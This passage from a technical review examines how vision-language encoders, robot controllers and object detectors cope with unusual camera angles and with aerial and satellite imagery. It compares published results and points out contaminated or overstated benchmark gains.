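Q_ij contains the five views whose vectors are nearest to view j. In an invented example, one view of a chair has five neighbours, each at a distance of 0.02, so its weight is 1/(5 × 0.02) = 10. A view from the ceiling whose five nearest neighbours are each 0.10 away has a weight of 1/(5 × 0.10) = 2, so it affects the centre much less. Before each round of training, a program recomputes the centres and picks the five outliers for each object. Training then moves those outliers closer to the centre.

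The centre therefore lies where the model already puts most of the views. If it puts most views of a chair near "stool", the alignment term alone would pull the correctly placed views towards "stool" as well. The captions counteract this because they always contain the word "chair".

Ruan and colleagues froze the text encoder and changed little of the image encoder. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 768×768 numbers and a rank of 8, as here, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. They also added a small attention module, VIformer, after the encoder:

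$$\tilde z=\alpha f_\theta(z)+(1-\alpha)z$$

With α = 0.1, the final vector is 0.9 times the encoder output z plus 0.1 times the VIformer output f_θ(z). Training updated 6.6 million of the 151 million parameters in the smallest CLIP model and 11.8 million of the 428 million in the largest.

### How much of the gain carries over to new objects

The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) before and after tuning. ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ contain renderings of objects from angles chosen to fool classifiers, and OOD-CV-Pose contains real photographs of objects in unusual poses.

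| Model | ImageNet-V+ | ImageNet-V | OOD-CV-Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.1 → 59.5 | 54.4 → 61.9 | 46.9 → 52.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 44.2 → 61.7 | 58.1 → 65.4 | 48.5 → 56.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 65.7 → 72.2 | 52.4 → 57.3 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.4 → 75.4 | 77.3 → 79.3 | 58.9 → 57.0 |

The gains on ImageNet-V+ are by far the largest but also the least reliable. Ruan and colleagues made ImageNet-V+ in 2023 from the 1,000 objects of IM3D, and they list 100,000 pictures of the same objects among the sources of MVCap. The test pictures show other angles, but the tuned models had apparently already seen these objects from many sides, with captions that named them. ImageNet-V comes from a separate, earlier set of 100 objects. The OpenCLIP models gained 6.5 to 7.5 points on it, well under half their gains on ImageNet-V+.

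The method therefore probably adds 5 to 8 points on new objects for the OpenCLIP models. MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, the best model before tuning, gained 2 points on ImageNet-V and lost about 2 on the real photographs.

In the LLaVA captioning test from the first section, the tuned encoder helped much more on ImageNet-V+ than on photographs of unusual poses. Under a stricter rule that required the caption to contain the category's name, scores rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+ and from 46.4% to 46.5% on the photographs. A larger LLaVA model and OpenFlamingo, another multimodal model, followed the same pattern. Here too, some of the improvement on ImageNet-V+ may come from the encoder having learned these particular objects, which would explain why scores on the photographs barely improved.

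Ruan and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributed, using OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. Average accuracy across four viewpoint tests was 53.4% before tuning and 56.0% after tuning on the 4.6 million new captions alone. Adding VIformer raised it to 57.5%, and adding the alignment term, which gave the largest gain, raised it to 62.3%.

Choosing the farthest views mattered much less. For ViT-B/32, the full method averaged 52.6% on these tests, compared with 42.8% for the untuned model. A version that used the same captions and VIformer but picked both the outliers and the centre at random reached 51.9%, so choosing the views carefully accounts for only 0.7 points of the 9.8-point gain.

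### What the tuning cost

Ruan and colleagues say that the tuned models perform about as well on other images, with no significant loss. For ViT-B/32, they report an average loss of 2.6 points on five tests with images from an unfamiliar source or in an unfamiliar style. The individual scores, in per cent, look worse.

| Test | ViT-B/32 before | ViT-B/32 after | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after |
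|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.8 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| OOD-CV (photographs) | 53.5 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.6 | 45.8 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 61.0 | 50.3 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 34.8 | 42.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |

The small model lost 10.7 points on renditions, 7.8 on sketches and 10.8 on CIFAR-100. Its average over five tests of unfamiliar images fell less because its score on one of them, ImageNet-O, rose by 8 points. The average over the other four fell from 56.6% to 51.5%, twice the reported loss for all five.

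ImageNet-O is also an odd test to include in an average. It contains pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories and was built to check whether a classifier can detect that none of its labels fit, so it is unclear what a correct label would be. Stronger models score lower on it. Before tuning, OpenCLIP scored 34.8% with ViT-B/32 and 24.0% with the much better ViT-L/14, so a higher score after tuning is at best weak evidence of robustness.

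The improvement on ImageNet also doesn't show whether the model forgot anything, because Ruan and colleagues mixed ImageNet's training images into the tuning data. CIFAR-100 and the sketches are better tests of that, since the tuning data contained nothing like them. The losses fit the evidence in the first section that CLIP's skill with sketches depends on having seen many of them.

ViT-L/14 lost much less, 3.2 points on renditions and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Its size may have helped, but it also trained for fewer steps with smaller batches, so it saw about 5 million pairs against 18 million for ViT-B/32. Anyone who uses the method should measure the loss on their own kind of image. The loss on CIFAR-100 is a bad sign for pictures from above, because small objects in aerial photographs have about as little detail as CIFAR-100's 32-pixel-wide images.

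### The earlier method, and what has followed

Omniview-Tuning grew out of adversarial training, in which a program searches for inputs that fool a network and the network then trains on them. *ViewFool* and the improved search described in the section on camera angle find viewpoints that fool a network. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) added the training step with a method called VIAT. In each round, VIAT updates these viewpoints for a few objects, renders images from them, and trains the classifier on one rendered image for every 32 ImageNet photographs. It can reuse viewpoints across objects of the same category, because different sofas, for example, tend to fool a network from similar angles.

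VIAT was tested on objects held out from training, one in ten from each of 100 categories. It raised a ViT-B/16 classifier's accuracy on deliberately difficult views from 29.1% to 83.1%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed near 93%. Training on random views of the same objects raised accuracy on the difficult views to 67.3%. Searching for the worst angles therefore improved on random views here, unlike in Omniview-Tuning, perhaps because the test angles were also found by searching.

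For a ResNet-50 classifier, VIAT raised accuracy by about 11 points on ImageNet-V but by only 1.4 points on the CO3D videos of real objects and 1.5 on ObjectNet. Ruan and colleagues also averaged a classifier's predictions over many nearby viewpoints and calculated how far the camera could turn before the averaged prediction might change. For ViT-B/16, this guaranteed radius grew on average from 0.167 to 0.201, where 0.1 corresponds to turns of up to 18° about one axis, 7° about another and 3° about the third. A drone's camera turns much further than this when it goes from a slanted view to one straight down.

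Computing time was the main reason to look for another method. The original *ViewFool* search took 8 hours per object on one graphics processor (GPU), and VIAT's search took 3 minutes. Even so, tuning a ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects took about 400 GPU hours, according to Ruan and colleagues. One round of Omniview-Tuning, which covers about 100,000 objects, takes about 12 GPU hours for a ViT-B encoder and 60 for a ViT-L. Judging by the number of training steps, the smallest model needed about three rounds, or 36 GPU hours. The hardware differs, but Omniview-Tuning clearly takes far less computing time per object.

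Later work has mostly tried to make the vectors of individual patches agree across views. *Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning* (2024) used LoRA in the last four blocks of an encoder to make the vectors of pixels that show the same point in space more similar. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) processes several pictures of a scene together and keeps the vectors for each point nearly constant, whereas DINOv2's drift as the camera moves. Both methods improved point matching between pictures, but matching tests geometry, and an encoder can match every point on a bus roof without connecting the roof with the word "bus". There may be no published repeat of Omniview-Tuning on a newer contrastive model such as SigLIP 2.

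This line of work offers limited evidence about aerial scenes. Each rendered image shows one everyday object, large in the frame and usually on a plain background. Tuning on these images could help a model recognise a car from a steep angle when the car fills the picture, but not when it covers half a patch, and it doesn't train the model on names like "permanent crop land". Ruan and colleagues didn't test on satellite scenes or drone photographs of streets, so tuning could improve performance there or reduce it, as it did on CIFAR-100.

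### Robots whose camera has moved

Much of the recent work on moved cameras concerns vision-language-action models, vision-language models that output a robot's movements instead of text. Developers usually tune them on demonstrations filmed from fixed positions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks, such as picking up a can of soup, then moved the camera that watches the robot or changed its field of view. The average success rate fell from 90.6% with the usual camera to 28.5% with the changed camera, where individual models ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%.

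This drop probably has a different cause from the drop in object-naming accuracy at unusual viewpoints. The same models did much worse when Fei and colleagues moved the target object, but several still performed well when they added extra objects to the table. The models seem to have memorised where objects appear in the image. A robot that reaches for a fixed spot in the image will miss after the camera moves, even if its encoder still recognises the object.

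A second camera on the robot's wrist can partly hide a model's sensitivity to the main camera's viewpoint. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time after the main camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

Training on paired views works well here. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared four ways of training one controller on the tasks from *LIBERO-Plus*. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

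| Training data | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Demonstrations from mixed cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| The same moments drawn from two cameras | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| The same pairs, with a penalty if the actions differ | 94.2 | 87.2 |

Simply mixing camera angles in training lowered scores at the usual camera by 12 points, much as Omniview-Tuning lowered accuracy on sketches. Training on pairs of views avoided that loss, and the consistency penalty raised scores for moved cameras by another 7 points. However, the method did worse at an elevation beyond those in training.

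Other robot controllers from 2026 still often fail when the camera moves. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trained a controller to work out the camera's position relative to the robot's base, which raised success from 18.3% to 44.5% on one hard task with unseen camera positions. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) had the best overall score in its comparison on *LIBERO-Plus* but scored only 60.9% when the camera moved, 14.9 points behind the best competitor.

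### Redrawing the picture from the old camera

Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, left the controller unchanged and altered the picture instead. Their program does this at every step of the robot's movement:

1. It takes pictures from the cameras in their new positions.
2. It passes them to a view-synthesis model, a network that draws a scene from a requested position, together with the old and the new camera positions.
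3. That network draws what the cameras would have seen from their old positions.
4. The controller receives the drawn pictures and chooses the next movement.

In symbols, if I is the new picture, C_new and C_old are the camera settings, F is the view-synthesis model, π is the frozen controller and l is the instruction, then the action is

$$a=\pi\big(F(I,\,C_{\text{new}},\,C_{\text{old}}),\;l\big)$$

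Rendering two views of 256×256 pixels takes about 37 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second. The method requires known camera positions. The next table shows average success rates, in per cent, for the controller π0.5 after small, medium and large shifts of the main camera. The largest shifts moved the main camera up to 15 cm and turned it up to 60°, and the wrist camera stayed in place.

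| Version of π0.5 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| Tuned on extra camera positions | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Unchanged, with redrawn pictures | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

Heo and colleagues also found that tuned controllers gradually got worse at the original camera position. Leaving the controller unchanged avoids this. The consistency experiment suggests that the loss depends on how the tuning is done.

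Re-rendering the input view helps only if the rendered images are good. On the hardest group of tasks, the controller alone succeeded 49.0% of the time after camera shifts. Adding a view-synthesis model trained only on real indoor videos lowered success to 33.2%, because the model produced blurry or distorted images of the simulated scenes. Training that model on 491 other simulated scenes raised success to 88.6%. Projecting the image with exact depth measurements gave 81.1%, and warping it as if everything lay flat on the table gave 31.7%.

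With the untuned network, a real robot arm succeeded about as often after a camera was moved as before, in four tasks with ten attempts each. Only one of the two cameras had moved, however, so the network still received one picture from a familiar position.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) applies a version of this idea to naming objects. It leaves CLIP unchanged and searches for a variant of each input picture that existing models rate as typical, changing the 3D viewpoint, flat rotation and lighting. The tests included rendered 3D objects and the CO3D videos, so this work is closer to the problem of this report than robot control is, but these objects are also large and seen from nearby.

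### Why height makes redrawing harder

A drone easily meets one of the requirements, since it usually records its height and camera direction. Surfaces missing from the photo are a bigger obstacle. The car in the earlier example is 120 pixels long when photographed from 100 m away. If its side is 1.5 m high, the side covers about 20 pixels of the picture's height at an elevation of 60°, 7 at 80° and none at 90°. A network has to invent the doors and wheels to draw the car as a pedestrian would see it.

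A re-rendering model can only invent the unseen sides of a car correctly if it has already recognized the object as a car. If it mistakes a bus roof for the top of a shipping container, it will draw the sides of a container, and CLIP will then label the image a container with more confidence than before. Heo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, noting that their method can fail when the only source camera is far from the target position or when large parts of the scene are hidden. Ruan and colleagues met a related problem when they rebuilt objects from single photographs for *AdvDreamer*. On its own, their search for misleading poses often produced distorted shapes.

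Depth is also harder to judge from far away. If two cameras are 25 cm apart, their views of an object 1 m away differ by about 14°, which reveals its shape. At 100 m, they differ by only 0.14°. A drone could restore the 14° difference by taking two photographs about 25 m apart, but anything that moved between shots would appear in the wrong place.

Lack of detail becomes a problem only at higher altitudes. For the car to fill the width of a 224-pixel picture, each pixel must cover 2 cm. From 100 m, each pixel in the original photograph covers 3.75 cm, so the network must generate about 3.5 pixels for each one it receives. From 400 m, it must generate 56.

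It is also unclear which view to render. For a robot controller trained with one known camera, the target can be that camera's view. But CLIP learned from photographs taken from many positions, and the best view differs between objects such as a horse and a plate. Heo and colleagues list the choice of target view as an open problem even for robots whose training cameras varied.

Warping a slanted photograph as if the ground were flat makes it look something like a satellite picture, without inventing any unseen parts of the scene. The warp is accurate for roads and fields but misplaces anything that stands above the ground. At a camera elevation angle of 45°, the roof of a car 1.5 m high lands 1.5 m from its true position. Warping could help a model trained on satellite images interpret a slanted drone photograph, but it makes the picture less like the images a web-trained model learned from.

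## Training on captioned aerial and satellite images

Developers can also train a contrastive model further on overhead images, but every image needs accompanying text, and few have any. Satellite images make up only about 0.03% of LAION-2B, and in 2023 the three standard remote-sensing datasets with hand-written captions had about 13,700 training images in total. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *RemoteCLIP* that a large CLIP model overfitted badly on so few images, memorising the training pairs instead of learning patterns that apply to new images. Most later work has looked for other sources of text.

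### Where the text comes from

Liu and colleagues made captions from labels that annotators had drawn for other purposes. They used ten image collections with boxes drawn around objects and four with a category marked for each pixel. In those four, a program traced the outline of each connected region and drew a box around it. Fixed rules turned each image's boxes into five sentences. One described the objects in the centre, one described those elsewhere, and three counted randomly chosen objects, using "many" or "a lot of" for more than ten.

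Together with the hand-written captions, this gave 165,745 images and 828,725 image-text pairs. About 35% of the images are drone photographs. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models further on this data to produce the RemoteCLIP family.

Captions written by rule are accurate but narrow. The smallest CLIP model in the paper averaged 50.6% on 12 collections of satellite and aerial scenes. Training it further on only the captions made from boxes lowered this to 21.4%, probably because a model trained only on captions about ships, cars and tennis courts gets worse at matching words such as "meadow" to images. Training on only the hand-written captions gave 48.8%. The two sets together gave 51.3%, slightly more than the untuned model, and adding the captions made from marked pixels raised this to 53.5%.

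RS5M, also from 2023, has about 5 million image-text pairs. It combines overhead images selected from large web collections with others captioned by a model. GeoRSCLIP is the CLIP model trained on RS5M.

SkyScript, the 2023 dataset from Wang and colleagues, takes its text from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers picked 400,000 random cells of the globe, each 0.01° of latitude by 0.01° of longitude, and looked up the mapped objects in them. They added objects with rare tags, such as burial mounds.
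2. Two small classifiers predicted whether each tag describes something visible from above and, if so, how sharp the image must be. A house number is never visible, while a coastline is visible at 10 metres per pixel.
3. A program fetched openly licensed images of each object, with between 10 cm and 30 m of ground per pixel.
4. It joined the tags into captions, such as "power pole, surrounded by power minor line with cables of 3".
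5. OpenAI's CLIP rated how well each image matched its caption, and the researchers kept the better half.

This left 2.6 million pairs with 29,000 different tags. The researchers checked 1,000 tags by hand and found 96.1% correct. The sharpest images come mainly from the United States and Europe.

The last step has the same weakness as LAION's filter, because CLIP gives low ratings to things it doesn't recognise. This weakness seems to have mattered little here, since models trained on the best-rated 20%, 30% and 50% of the pairs all averaged between 59.8% and 59.9% on seven test collections.

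Ground Remote Alignment, a 2023 method from Mall and colleagues, uses no aerial captions. It pairs a satellite image with ordinary photographs taken at the same place, and trains the satellite encoder to produce vectors like those CLIP gives the photographs. CLIP already gives a photograph of a harbour a vector close to that of the word "harbour", so the satellite image's vector ends up close to that word's too.

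Of these four methods, Ground Remote Alignment deals most directly with viewpoint, because it links images taken from above to photographs taken on the ground. Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* that the method is limited because ground photographs are scarce in remote regions and many show details not visible from overhead. For example, a photograph of someone's lunch would pull the vector for an aerial image of a restaurant towards food.

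### Gains over untuned CLIP, and a contaminated test

In September 2026, Miao and colleagues compared these older models with their own OmniRSCLIP. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. All the models use ViT-L/14.

| Model | AID | WHU-RS19 | Optimal-31 | RS-C11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 69.5 | 85.8 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| GeoRSCLIP | 75.5 | 92.1 | 85.9 | 75.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | 88.5 | 96.1 | 88.2 | 70.8 |
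| DGTRS-CLIP | 77.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 82.6 |
| OmniRSCLIP | 85.4 | 96.5 | 90.3 | 79.3 |

Every tuned model beats untuned CLIP on every collection. GeoRSCLIP's average gain is 7.4 points, and RemoteCLIP's is 11.0.

RemoteCLIP's 88.5% on AID should not count as a zero-shot score. Hachnochi and colleagues note that its training set included images that are also in AID, so the model had already been trained on some of the test pictures and their captions. Liu and colleagues did look for duplicates by computing a perceptual hash for each image, a short code that reflects what the image looks like, and treating two images as copies if their codes differed in fewer than two places. This catches straightforward copies but would probably miss a cropped or rotated version.

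The other three collections give an idea of how much the overlap helped. RemoteCLIP averages 85.0% on them and GeoRSCLIP 84.6%, so RemoteCLIP's lead comes almost entirely from AID. It gained 19 points over CLIP on AID and about 8 on the others. If it had gained 8 points on AID too, it would have scored about 78%, close to DGTRS-CLIP. This estimate is rough because gains differ a lot between collections.

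Published scores for RemoteCLIP on AID also differ. Liu and colleagues report 87.9% for the ViT-L/14 version and Wang and colleagues report 70.9%, although both give untuned CLIP between 69% and 70%. The two teams may have tested different releases of RemoteCLIP, since different prompts would probably have changed CLIP's score too. Hachnochi and colleagues list 91.3%, but that score is from the smaller ViT-B/32, while the RESISC45 score beside it is from ViT-L/14.

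Retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the image that belongs to a caption, have a similar problem. RemoteCLIP's training data included parts of the three caption collections that most papers use for these tests. Its retrieval scores show how well it does on familiar collections, so it is unfair to compare them with those of GeoRSCLIP or SkyCLIP.

A gain can also look too large when the models being compared started from different weights. In a 2025 comparison on eight collections, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 averaged 39.7% and SkyCLIP, which was trained on SkyScript, averaged 53.0%. But SkyCLIP's ViT-B/32 started from weights that other developers had trained on LAION-2B, and that starting model already averaged about 48.5% on the same collections, according to Wang and colleagues' figures. So roughly 9 points of the 13-point gap existed before SkyScript training began.

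### Map tags against web captions

Training on LAION-RS, a set of satellite images and captions from the web, raised Wang and colleagues' ViT-L/14 model from 53.8% to 57.9%. Training it on map tags instead raised it to 59.9%, so the gain from web captions was about two thirds as large.

SkyScript is more than three times as large as LAION-RS, but size explains little of the difference. The model trained on the best-rated fifth of SkyScript, about a million pairs, did nearly as well as the one trained on the best-rated half.

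The advantage of map tags came almost entirely from two of the seven collections, PatternNet (80.9% against 72.7%) and Million-AID (67.5% against 60.8%). Web captions did better on EuroSAT (54.3% against 51.3%), and the two models were within 2 points of each other on the other four collections.

People who post aerial photographs write about the place and rarely mention details such as the road surface, which has its own field in OpenStreetMap. Training on map tags improved recognition of these details more than training on web captions did. In choosing among asphalt, concrete, grass, gravel and sand for a road's surface, untuned ViT-L/14 was right 42.7% of the time, the model trained on web captions 53.4%, and the one trained on map tags 67.5%. For six roof shapes, the scores were 37.5%, 40.5% and 46.8%.

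### What newer models add

*FarSLIP* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP on overhead images in two stages. The first stage uses RS5M and adds a loss term that compares the whole picture with an enlarged crop of it. Training averages the model's patch vectors for the cropped area in the whole picture, averages its patch vectors for the enlarged crop, and moves the two averages closer together. This teaches the model to represent detail in the whole picture that is easier to see in the crop, which should help with small objects.

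Earlier methods compared the patches with the crop's single summary vector instead. On overhead images, this lowered zero-shot accuracy from 64.1% to 63.1%. Li and colleagues found that the summary vector mostly reflects whatever dominates the crop, such as a field, so the comparison trains the patch vectors to leave out smaller objects, such as a tractor in that field.

The second stage uses MGRS-200k, about 200,000 images from 16 object-detection collections, with over a million labelled boxes and captions written by a multimodal language model. On the same eight collections as before, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 averaged 46.8%, GeoRSCLIP 61.0% and FarSLIP 62.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on millions of overhead image-caption pairs, and FarSLIP's newer method added about one percentage point.

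Adding more data of the same kind also brings diminishing gains. In Li and colleagues' experiments with ordinary contrastive training on RS5M, ViT-B/16 scored 50.6% before tuning, 62.0% after training on half a million pairs, and 64.1% after training on 2.5 million.

The largest effort so far is RS-SigLIP2MR, which Hachnochi and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. They tuned SigLIP 2 on more than 200 million examples from three main sources. The first contains satellite and aerial images that Gemini captioned using landmarks from Google Maps as context. The second contains overhead images selected from the web collection WebLI, with their original text. The third covers nearly all of the Earth's land at 10 to 50 cm per pixel, with captions by Gemini. They then trained the model further on image crops of about 4 million labelled objects, such as boats and oil wells.

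Training on captioned aerial and satellite images raised SigLIP 2's accuracy by an average of about 6 points across five collections of labelled scenes. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 80.4% on RESISC45 but only from 75.6% to 76.0% on AID, where ambiguous categories may be the main obstacle.

Hachnochi and colleagues argue that choosing one label per image is a poor test of what analysts do. Someone searching an archive for "car parked on grass" wants all the matching images. They therefore measure how high the model ranks the matches for each query j:

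$$AP_j=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} I_j(r)\,P_j(r)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k_j} i/\sqrt{i}},\qquad P_j(r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\sum_{i=1}^{r} I_j(i)$$

I_j(r) is 1 if the image at rank r matches the query and 0 otherwise, n is the number of images, and k_j is the number of matches. If a query has two matches and the model ranks them first and third, the score is (1 + 2/√3)/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.89. The usual version divides by r instead of √r and would give 0.83, so this version lowers the score less when matches are further down the list.

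The table gives the average score over all queries, times 100, for images 224 pixels wide. PE-Core is a general contrastive model from 2025.

| Model | Nine regional sets | 1 million US images | SkySpector | DOTA2 | FAIR1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, untuned | 58.1 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 58.9 | 45.0 |
| PE-Core, untuned | 61.9 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 64.9 | 46.0 |
| GeoRSCLIP | 54.6 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 38.7 |
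| RemoteCLIP | 39.1 | 28.2 | 36.7 | 66.8 | 43.3 |
| RS-SigLIP2MR | 71.0 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 69.9 | 48.1 |

The specialised models of 2023 now do worse than general models not tuned on overhead images. PE-Core beats GeoRSCLIP on all five tests. RemoteCLIP does well only on DOTA2, a later version of a dataset it was trained on. A user choosing a model should therefore try a recent general one before an old specialised one.

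RS-SigLIP2MR leads on every test, but its margin varies widely. It beats PE-Core by 9 points on the regional sets and by 14 on the million US images, both of which its own developers built. On SkySpector, a 412-query test from another team, it leads by 0.7 points. The developers' training data may resemble their own test queries more than it resembles SkySpector's.

Hachnochi and colleagues also trained a version for images 512 pixels wide. On SkySpector, DOTA2 and FAIR1M, where the larger image shows the same ground in more detail, this version scored only 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than the 224-pixel version.

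### Detectors that learn from both views

Open-vocabulary detectors do badly on overhead images, but training them on such images can damage what they have already learned. Kini, Gupta and Shah (2025), in *Cross-View Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, tried to avoid this by linking each aerial object to ground photographs of the same kind of object. They started from the detector OWLv2 and bounding boxes from xView, a satellite image collection with 60 object categories.

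For the 12 categories that also exist in LVIS, a labelled collection of everyday photographs, they paired each aerial object with a ground-level one of the same category. For the other 48, OWLv2 itself searched ground photographs for examples. With pictures from the web collection CC12M, this produced 310,548 pairs. The training loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(f(a_i)\cdot f(g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(f(a_i)\cdot f(g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

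where a_i is an aerial object, g_i its ground-level partner and f the image encoder. This is CLIP's image-to-text loss with a ground photograph in place of the caption. The vectors of the ground photographs stay fixed, so only the aerial ones move. The pairing has a flaw, because if a batch contains two cars, the loss pushes each aerial car away from the other's ground-level partner.

A second loss ties each aerial object to several names that ChatGPT supplied. A helicopter, for example, is also a "chopper" and a "rotorcraft". The added names increased the number of category names from 60 to 360. The next table shows mean average precision, in per cent, on the 12 shared categories.

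| Version of OWLv2 | Ground photographs (LVIS) | Satellite images (xView) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31.8 | 8.7 |
| Tuned on aerial images only | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| Tuned to match ground photographs and names | 29.4 | 32.3 |

Ordinary tuning lowered the score on everyday photographs by 11.1 points and raised it on satellite images by only 2.2, a suspiciously small gain when the training and test images came from the same collection. On all 60 xView categories, the tuned OWLv2 scored 12.7%, while YOLOv11, an ordinary detector trained on the same data, scored 34.9%. The ordinary tuning was probably done poorly, which would make the new method look better by comparison. The 11.1-point loss on everyday photographs may be unusual for the same reason.

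Comparing the two losses is more informative because the rest of the set-up stays the same. With LVIS as the only source of ground photographs, the names alone gave 26.1% on xView, the ground photographs alone gave 32.4%, and both together gave 33.3%. On DOTAv2, which Kini and colleagues did not train on, the scores were 20.0%, 25.1% and 27.1%. Linking aerial views with ground views therefore helped more than adding synonyms.

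In *CrossVL*, Liu and Luo (2026) used real pairs of views from MAVREC, which has 8,605 training pairs. Each pair has a ground picture and a drone picture taken at the same moment, with the drone flying at 25 to 45 m. The two pictures don't overlap, so no object appears in both, but they share the same place, weather, light and kinds of object.

The method tunes Florence-2, a vision-language model that writes out object names and box coordinates as text. The first third of training uses only matched pairs. The share of pairs then falls steadily, and the last third uses randomly chosen pictures. An extra module, removed after training, estimates how crowded a scene is and processes its features in one of three ways or a mixture of them.

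The module also moves the image's features closer to those of the text prompt. The prompt is the same request to detect objects for every image, so this probably stabilizes training more than it teaches the model the names of objects.

Mean average precision on the drone pictures rose from 58.7% to 61.0%, and the gap between ground and drone pictures shrank from 8.6 to 6.7 points. Precision on ground pictures must therefore have risen slightly too, from about 67.3% to 67.7%. The extra module alone gave 60.7% on drone pictures, so the order of the training pictures added little. The gain is much smaller than that of Kini and colleagues, but Liu and Luo compared their method with a well-tuned baseline and averaged over three training runs.

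### The angle, the sensor or the vocabulary

Scene collections contain only images taken from above, so they can't show what a tuned model has learned. A higher score on RESISC45 after tuning could mean that the model now recognises things from overhead, copes better with coarse or oddly coloured images, or has learned what a "thermal power station" is.

Part of the gain comes from learning vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that freezing CLIP's text encoder while training on RS5M lowered average accuracy from 65.2% to 62.5%, and they suggest that the encoder doesn't know the field's terms well enough. But Wang and colleagues found that freezing the image encoder hurt performance more than freezing the text encoder, which means that much of what the models learn is about the images.

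Training on overhead images doesn't always improve results on other overhead images. RemoteCLIP, trained mostly on high-resolution images, did worse than CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in which each pixel covers 10 m. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 17.2% for the smallest version and from 47.1% to 36.0% for the ViT-B/32 version. Liu and colleagues suspect the difference in resolution, though EuroSAT's categories also differ from the object names in RemoteCLIP's training captions.

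Images with more than three colour bands need a further adjustment. Miao and colleagues replaced CLIP's first layer with one that takes any number of bands. Compared with reducing the bands to three, this raised average retrieval recall from 35.9% to 41.1% on multispectral images, but by only about 1 to 1.5 points on radar images and ordinary colour photographs.

Drone photographs are a better test of camera angle, since many are oblique and show familiar things. Li and colleagues tested models on eight datasets where the task is to assign a category to every pixel. Each category is scored by the intersection over union (IoU) of its predicted and true areas, and the table gives the average score in per cent for ViT-B/32 models.

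| Model | Three drone collections | Five satellite and aircraft collections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 33.0 | 23.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| SkyCLIP | 31.5 | 24.0 |
| GeoRSCLIP | 32.7 | 25.6 |
| FarSLIP | 36.0 | 27.2 |

Training on satellite images helped little with drone pictures in this comparison. GeoRSCLIP scored 1.8 points higher than CLIP on the satellite and aircraft images but 0.3 points lower on the drone pictures. With the larger ViT-B/16, it scored about 2 points higher on both. The remote-sensing chat models' poor results on drone photographs are consistent with the first result, though the models' age could also explain them.

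RemoteCLIP did worst on drone pictures, although a third of its training images were drone photographs. Training on images from the right angle is evidently not enough if the captions list only a few kinds of object and the test includes roads and vegetation. RemoteCLIP also did worse than untuned CLIP (21.4% against 37.1%) on Potsdam, an aerial collection that was in its training set. Captions for whole images don't necessarily improve the vectors of individual patches, which this task depends on.

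FarSLIP improved on drone pictures, mostly in its first training stage, which used the same RS5M data as GeoRSCLIP. The main difference is FarSLIP's comparison with enlarged crops, which suggests that it learned more about small objects than about the angle. TIPS, a general model with no special training on overhead images, scored 43.4% on the drone collections, more than any of the specialised models, but it received images 448 pixels wide, while the others received 224.

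The detector of Kini and colleagues is the strongest evidence for transfer from satellite to drone images. It learned its aerial objects from xView and scored 45.0% on VisDrone, where most images are oblique. YOLOv11 scored 40.8% after training on VisDrone itself. A detector rarely beats one that was trained on the test dataset when it was not, so this result needs repeating. If it holds, the reason may be that training linked ground photographs with satellite images, and an oblique view lies between the two.

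A more direct test would use photographs of the same vehicles at several angles and a fixed size in pixels, and compare a model's performance on them before and after training on satellite images. A much larger gain at 90° than at 30° would mean that the model had learned to handle the overhead angle. There may be no published test of this kind.

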